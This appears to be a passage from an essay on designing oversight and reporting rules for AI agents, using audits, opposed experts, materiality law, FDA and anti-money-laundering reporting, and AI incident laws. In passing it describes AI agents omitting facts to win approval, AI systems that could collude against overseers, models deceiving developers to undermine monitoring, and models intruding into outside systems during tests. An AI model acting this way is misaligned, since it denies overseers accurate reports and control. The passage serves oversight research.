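Leakage is the largest amount by which the adviser's report, or a bias in the grader, can shift the probability of any set of grades. Suppose pay ranges from 0 to 10, the adviser earns 2 more by being honest, and it would gain 3 by steering the decision. With 5% leakage, honesty isn't guaranteed, because its advantage of 2 would have to exceed 3 + 1 = 4, where the 1 comes from leakage. Multiplying all pay by ten solves this, because 20 is more than 3 + 10. But with 15% leakage, no increase in pay is enough, because the leakage term grows faster than honesty's advantage, so the overseer has to reduce the leakage itself. Grading a random half of the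 reports by a method the adviser can't influence would cut it to 7.5%, and a large enough increase in pay would then work.

### Auditing what the reporter left out

An overseer can also deter omissions by choosing some reports at random and reading all the material behind them. It should sample whole cases rather than single omitted facts, because facts that are harmless separately can be damning when read together.

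Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested random checks on pollution auditors in a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories stayed under the existing system, in which they chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, when the true figures were typically higher. The researchers assigned auditors to the other factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, according to 3ie (2019), a body that funds evaluations of development programmes. Independent agencies rechecked some of the readings. The auditors knew this could happen but not when, according to EPIC's summary of the experiment, which has the same title as the paper. In the second year, they also earned a bonus for accuracy.

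The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. This is unusually good evidence because it includes a change in the pollution itself as well as in the reports. But the researchers introduced several reforms together, so we can't tell how much random checking would achieve if the audited company still paid the auditor.

A small number of audits may work better if the overseer announces which group of tasks they will come from. Kamenica describes a model by Edward Lazear in which police want to deter speeding but can't patrol every road. The same reasoning applies to audits. Suppose a reporter gains 1 from each omission and loses 5 if an audit finds it. If the overseer can audit only 10% of reports and spreads the audits evenly across tasks, the expected penalty is 0.5, which is less than the gain and deters nothing. If the overseer announces that it will audit 20% of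 reports on half of the tasks and none on the rest, the expected penalty on that half is 1, just enough to deter omissions there. The overseer should choose the half where omissions would do the most damage.

Auditors can find only what someone recorded. Like the prosecutor, a company that controls its agent's logging can avoid awkward evidence by never collecting it. The overseer therefore needs some say in what the logs contain.

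### A second reporter with opposed interests

A defence lawyer with the same powers of investigation would defeat the prosecutor's plan. Half of the defendants with a "guilty" result are innocent, so the lawyer would run a further test to show which ones. If any doubt remained, one side could gain by investigating further, so the judge would end up knowing the truth.

Opposition also helps when experts are scored on their predictions. Hudson, in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), considers two or more experts who predict the results of each action and whose scores add up to zero. The principal takes the most favourable prediction for each action and chooses the action that looks best. One expert can't block a good plan by predicting bad results, because the principal will use a rival's more favourable forecast. An expert who overpraises a bad plan loses points to a more accurate rival when the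 plan goes ahead. Since one expert's gain is another's loss, they can't all gain by steering the principal towards outcomes that are easy to predict. Hudson proves that the principal chooses the best action in every equilibrium, which is impossible with a single expert scored in the ordinary way.

Adding reporters doesn't always help. Persson cites work by Navin Kartik and others in which each additional expert has less incentive to do costly research, and the decision-maker can end up worse off. Two AI systems built from the same model might also overlook the same facts or cooperate against the overseer. Opposed scores would then give the overseer a false sense of security.

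### Trying actions that nobody recommended

If an overseer always follows advice, it never learns what would have happened otherwise. Chen et al. (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, solve this by giving every action some chance of being chosen. The expert predicts the result of each action, and the overseer usually picks the action with the best predicted result but occasionally tries another. The overseer then divides the expert's score for the chosen action's prediction by the probability of choosing that action. If the overseer tries an action 1% of the time, it multiplies the score by 100 when it does, so the expert's average reward for an honest prediction is the same as if the overseer always tried that action. Unlike the share scheme, this can reward honest predictions about every outcome of every action.

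The drawback is that the overseer must commit to sometimes doing what it believes is wrong. In the harmful-action example, allowing an action after an alert from the improved monitor has an expected loss of 8.3, compared with 1 for holding it. If the alert were certain to be right, allowing the action would lose 100 each time. The rare, heavily multiplied scores also make the expert's pay erratic.

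Trials in the other direction lose much less. If an agent recommends allowing an action, the overseer can hold and inspect it anyway, for a loss of 1. Inspecting a random 1% of such actions loses about 10 for every 1,000 the agent recommends allowing, and shows how often those recommendations are wrong, provided the agent can't tell in advance which actions the overseer will inspect.

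## How reporting rules decide what an overseer must be told

An auditor can call something an omission only if the reporter had a duty to include it. Lawmakers, military staffs, aircraft designers and drug regulators have had to define such duties. Some of their rules require reporting a fact if it would matter to a decision, and others require a report when a certain event or harm has occurred.

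### What a reasonable shareholder would want to know

American securities law uses a decision-based test. In 1969, National Industries bought 34% of TSC Industries, and TSC's board then proposed selling all of TSC's assets to National. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a joint statement asking them to vote for the deal. Northway, a shareholder, sued, arguing that the statement left out important facts. The rules forbid misleading omissions of "material" facts, so the courts had to decide what "material" means.

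In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a fact is material only if there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. An appeals court had used a looser test, which counted any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Court worried that under that test, managers afraid of being sued would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

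A fact can be material without having decision value in the strict sense. The shareholder doesn't have to prove that it would have changed anyone's vote, only that it would likely have significantly altered the "total mix" of information. The Court chose this weaker test because nobody can say for certain how a vote would have gone, and because managers control what the statement contains, so doubts should count against them. The test also suits a report with many readers, since a fact that leaves most votes unchanged may still sway shareholders who were nearly undecided.

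The "total mix" works much like marginal value. The statement said that National owned 34% of TSC and had nominated five of its ten directors, so shareholders already knew that National had influence. It left out that National's president chaired TSC's board, but the Court refused to rule that this fact was obviously material. The Court reached the same conclusion when it considered the omissions about control together. Considering omissions together is a useful check on a reporter that leaves out several facts and defends each omission separately.

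TSC's shareholders would be paid partly in warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. The warrants were trading at $5.25, but shareholders were also not told that the investment bank that had called the deal fair thought they were worth about $3.50. The appeals court calculated that the lower figure cut the apparent premium on TSC's common stock from 22% to 2%. The companies replied that the premium was still 14% based on share prices when they set the terms. The Supreme Court left this question for a trial.

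A company has to apply the test before any court does. Perkins Coie's *The Loneliness of Making the Materiality Decision* (2021), a law firm's blog post, describes a company lawyer who realises that they alone must make the decision. It notes that the Supreme Court repeated the test in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). That case also dealt with events that may never happen, such as a merger still under negotiation. Companies have to weigh the probability of such an event against its size, much as in calculating an expected payoff.

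### Letting the overseer write the list

American military commanders tell their staff in advance which information is critical to making a timely decision. Each such item is called a commander's critical information requirement. For example, a commander who must send reserves either north or south might ask whether the enemy has moved bridging equipment to the northern river. The staff report the answer as soon as they have it, and drop the question once the commander has decided. Army doctrine favours a short list, because staff can remember it and recognise an answer when they see one.

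A commander can list questions only for decisions he or she has foreseen. Army doctrine has used the term "exceptional information" for information the commander would have asked for if he or she had thought of it, and staff are supposed to report that too. This works if the staff understand what the commander is trying to do and want the same thing. But an AI agent seeking approval has a reason to answer only the listed questions.

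Aircraft designers also have to decide when to report a fault. On Airbus airliners, the warning system holds back most messages from about 80 knots during the take-off run until the aircraft reaches about 1,500 feet. Pilots can safely stop for a minor fault at low speed, but at high speed the aircraft could run off the end of the runway, so only a few failures, such as an engine fire, justify stopping. A message about a cabin fan can't improve the pilots' choice at that point, but it could startle them into a dangerous stop.

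The crew loses very little, because the system shows the message later in the climb. The display shows a note that warnings are being held back, so the crew knows that silence doesn't mean everything is working. The designers can hold warnings back safely because they know what the decision is, when the pilots have to make it and how bad each mistake would be. Few overseers of AI agents face such a predictable decision.

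### Safety reports from drug trials

Companies that test new drugs in the United States must quickly tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about serious, unexpected reactions that the drugs may have caused. CTTI, a body that works to improve clinical trials, describes in its *Safety Reporting Meeting Summary* (2021) how the FDA tried to narrow this duty. In 2010, the agency published a rule that told companies not to send urgent reports of individual cases when there was little reason to believe the drug was responsible. According to CTTI's *Safety Reporting Meeting Presentation Slides* (2021), one goal of the rule was to "eliminate uninformative individual case reports".

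The rule follows the logic of Bayes' theorem. If a drug trial enrols elderly heart patients, some of them will have heart attacks even if the drug is safe, so a single heart attack is almost no evidence that the drug is dangerous. Under the rule, companies should compare how often such events occur in treated and untreated patients, and report them if the treated group has more. A single case is enough if the event is rare and strongly linked to drugs, as with some kinds of liver injury.

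In a 2016 paper, Jonathan Jarow and colleagues at the FDA concluded that most of these urgent reports are uninformative. The FDA's cancer office received an average of 17,686 of them a year from 2006 to 2014, or about 48 a day, and the number per drug under study seems to have risen slightly after the new rule. When the reviewers checked 160 randomly chosen reports from 2015, they judged only 22, or 14%, informative. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be from 9% to 20%.

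A share of 14% isn't necessarily bad, since it can be right to act on every alert even when most are false. But someone with medical training has to read each drug report, and the reviewers warned that the useless ones can make real dangers harder to detect. The reviewers didn't measure how many dangers the FDA missed.

Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says* quotes Jarow's complaint that companies "pull the fire alarm" too often. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory professionals, the review recommended that companies find out why they over-report. One likely reason is that a company has much more to fear from failing to report a real danger than from sending a useless report, and the 2010 rule did little to change that.

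### How higher fines can produce less information

In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (a 2006 working paper whose final version appeared in a journal in 2011), the economist Előd Takáts models this incentive for banks, which have to report transfers that might be money laundering. In the model, the government fines a bank only if it prosecutes someone for a transfer that the bank didn't report, so there is no fine for reporting an innocent customer. The bank can report a transfer or stay silent, but it can't convey how suspicious the transfer looked.

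To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose 100 of 1,000 transfers are laundering. A bank that monitors its transfers sees a warning sign in 90 of these and in 90 of the 900 innocent ones. If it reports only transfers with a warning sign, it files 180 reports, half of which are correct. Of the 820 unreported transfers, 10, or 1.2%, are laundering.

The government can't investigate every transfer, so it concentrates on those most likely to be laundering. Suppose its best policy is to investigate each transfer with a probability equal to the chance that it is laundering. It then investigates half of the reported transfers and 1.2% of the others, about 100 in total, and catches 45 launderers.

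If a transfer has no warning sign and the bank stays silent, it pays a fine only if the transfer is laundering and the government also investigates it. The expected fine is therefore 1.2% × 1.2% of the full fine. If filing a report costs the bank 0.1, silence is cheaper as long as the full fine is below about 672. Above that, the bank saves money by reporting every transfer.

When the bank reports everything, the government learns nothing from a report. It still carries out 100 investigations, but has to choose them at random:

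| Fine | What the bank does | Reports per 1,000 transfers | Launderers caught out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Doesn't monitor | 0 | 10 |
| About 108 to 672 | Reports suspicious transfers | 180 | 45 |
| Above 672 | Reports every transfer | 1,000 | 10 |

The lower limit of 108 assumes that monitoring also costs 0.1 per transfer. With a smaller fine, the bank would rather risk the occasional penalty than pay to monitor. Very high fines lead to no more launderers being caught than no fines, and they are worse overall because the bank pays to monitor transfers and file useless reports.

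In this model, the government should lower the fine when laundering becomes more harmful. If each case does 50% more harm, the government investigates unreported transfers 50% more often, so not reporting becomes riskier for the bank even if the fine stays the same. The highest fine that avoids useless reports then falls from 672 to about 448. Takáts also suggests charging banks a fee for each report. A fee of 0.1 would double the cost of reporting and raise the highest fine that avoids useless reports from 672 to about 1,345.

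Takáts's American evidence is consistent with the model. Fines rose after 2001, when AmSouth Bank was fined $50 million, among other cases, and banks filed more reports. Prosecutions fell, although estimated laundering was stable, and regulators complained of "defensive filing". But prosecutions may have fallen because prosecutors' priorities changed for unrelated reasons, and these trends can't distinguish that explanation from the model's.

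Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, found that Italian banks filed more reports after an inspection, and that the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. This is consistent with Takáts's model, in which pressure improves reporting until the fine gets too high. It is also a reason not to assume that every increase in reports means more noise.

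Two of the model's assumptions are easier to change for AI systems than for banks. A developer can attach a probability to each report, so the overseer can tell a strong suspicion from a weak one. Takáts also assumes that no one can later reconstruct what the bank knew. If a developer keeps its logs, a regulator can check whether a report was reasonable, and can excuse a developer that filed no report because there was nothing suspicious to see.

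### What triggers a report under AI laws

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most computationally demanding AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Loss of control of a model, and theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), count only if someone dies or is injured as a result.

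All of these reporting requirements are triggered by harm, but the law has one other that can apply before anyone gets hurt. A developer must report a model that deceives it to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach and gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident. The European Union's AI Act also bases its reporting duties mainly on harm. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, providers of those systems must report incidents that lead to death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or violations of fundamental rights. They will generally have 15 days to report, but only 10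 for a death and 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code for those developers covers serious security breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights, and sets a five-day deadline for reporting them.

None of these laws makes the duty to report depend on whether the report could change what the regulator does. The closest is a separate duty in California to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, since the police or emergency services might still prevent the harm.

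Harm is a relatively clear trigger for reporting, and it keeps the number of reports low. But it excludes near misses, which may be the best warning an overseer gets. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Nobody seems to have been injured, so California's law probably didn't require a report. Anthropic notified the affected organisations and published the cases anyway.

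### Evidence missing from the public version

Companies also publish longer assessments of the risks from their models, and someone who reads only the public version may reach different conclusions from someone who reads the full text. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In the public version, the company acknowledged that its monitoring didn't cover all use of its agents and that there were simple ways to disable it. Anthropic withheld the details, partly to keep them out of the training data of future models.

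Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), read the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

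Someone deciding whether the July models were too dangerous to use might have reached the same answer from either version. The examples matter more to an overseer deciding whether to rely on the same monitoring for a more capable model. The reviewers were also limited to Anthropic's internal report, while later reviewers received access to other records. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

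In a later investigation, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the redactions and lists in a table which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, says that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. These statements show readers how much the redactions matter, but they don't replace the missing evidence.

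In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just their verdicts. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. But if readers see only a verdict, they can't tell whether the investigator was careful or merely friendly to the company.

### Three designs and how they fail

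A rule could require developers to report everything. This avoids arguments about what is important, and software can search the reports for things no person would have time to find. But a developer can bury a serious problem among thousands of trivial ones and later truthfully say that it told the regulator. The FDA's experience suggests that serious problems can get buried even when no one intends it.

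A rule could instead require a report only when something crosses a threshold. This produces fewer reports but gives people a reason to stay just below the threshold. Takáts describes money launderers who split large deposits into smaller ones because American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. A developer that applies its own threshold may also judge itself leniently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

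Thresholds can also hide patterns. Suppose an agent's actions each have a 0.9% chance of being harmful, just below the 1% threshold in the harmful-action example. The agent never triggers a report, and allowing each action is the right decision. But about nine in 1,000 of its actions are harmful, compared with the usual five, and a regulator deciding whether to suspend the agent would want to know that. The FDA's rule addresses this problem by having companies compare totals as well as individual cases.

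The remaining design is a short report backed by full records that the overseer can inspect. The report takes little attention to read, and the design makes omissions riskier if someone checks a random sample. It fails if nobody checks the records, or if they are incomplete or gone by the time somebody does.

Anthropic's security incidents show why old records matter. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four cases. It missed the fourth because the search left out a set of tests with internet access. Anthropic found that case, which dated from January, in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The EU's AI Act generally requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but logs kept for only six months would have been gone by August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using software to pick out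 9.2 million for an AI model to review, and found no other cases as serious.

For most AI systems, the short report with open records seems the best of these designs, because a mistake about what to include can still be corrected later. It works poorly in an emergency, when the overseer has no time to inspect the records, so it also needs a threshold for urgent warnings. California's law combines some of these elements. An incident report must contain a short, plain statement of what happened. A developer that redacts its published safety documents must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the original text for five years. But keeping a document doesn't by itself give anyone outside the company the right to read it, and a regulator with that right would still need the staff and software to use it.
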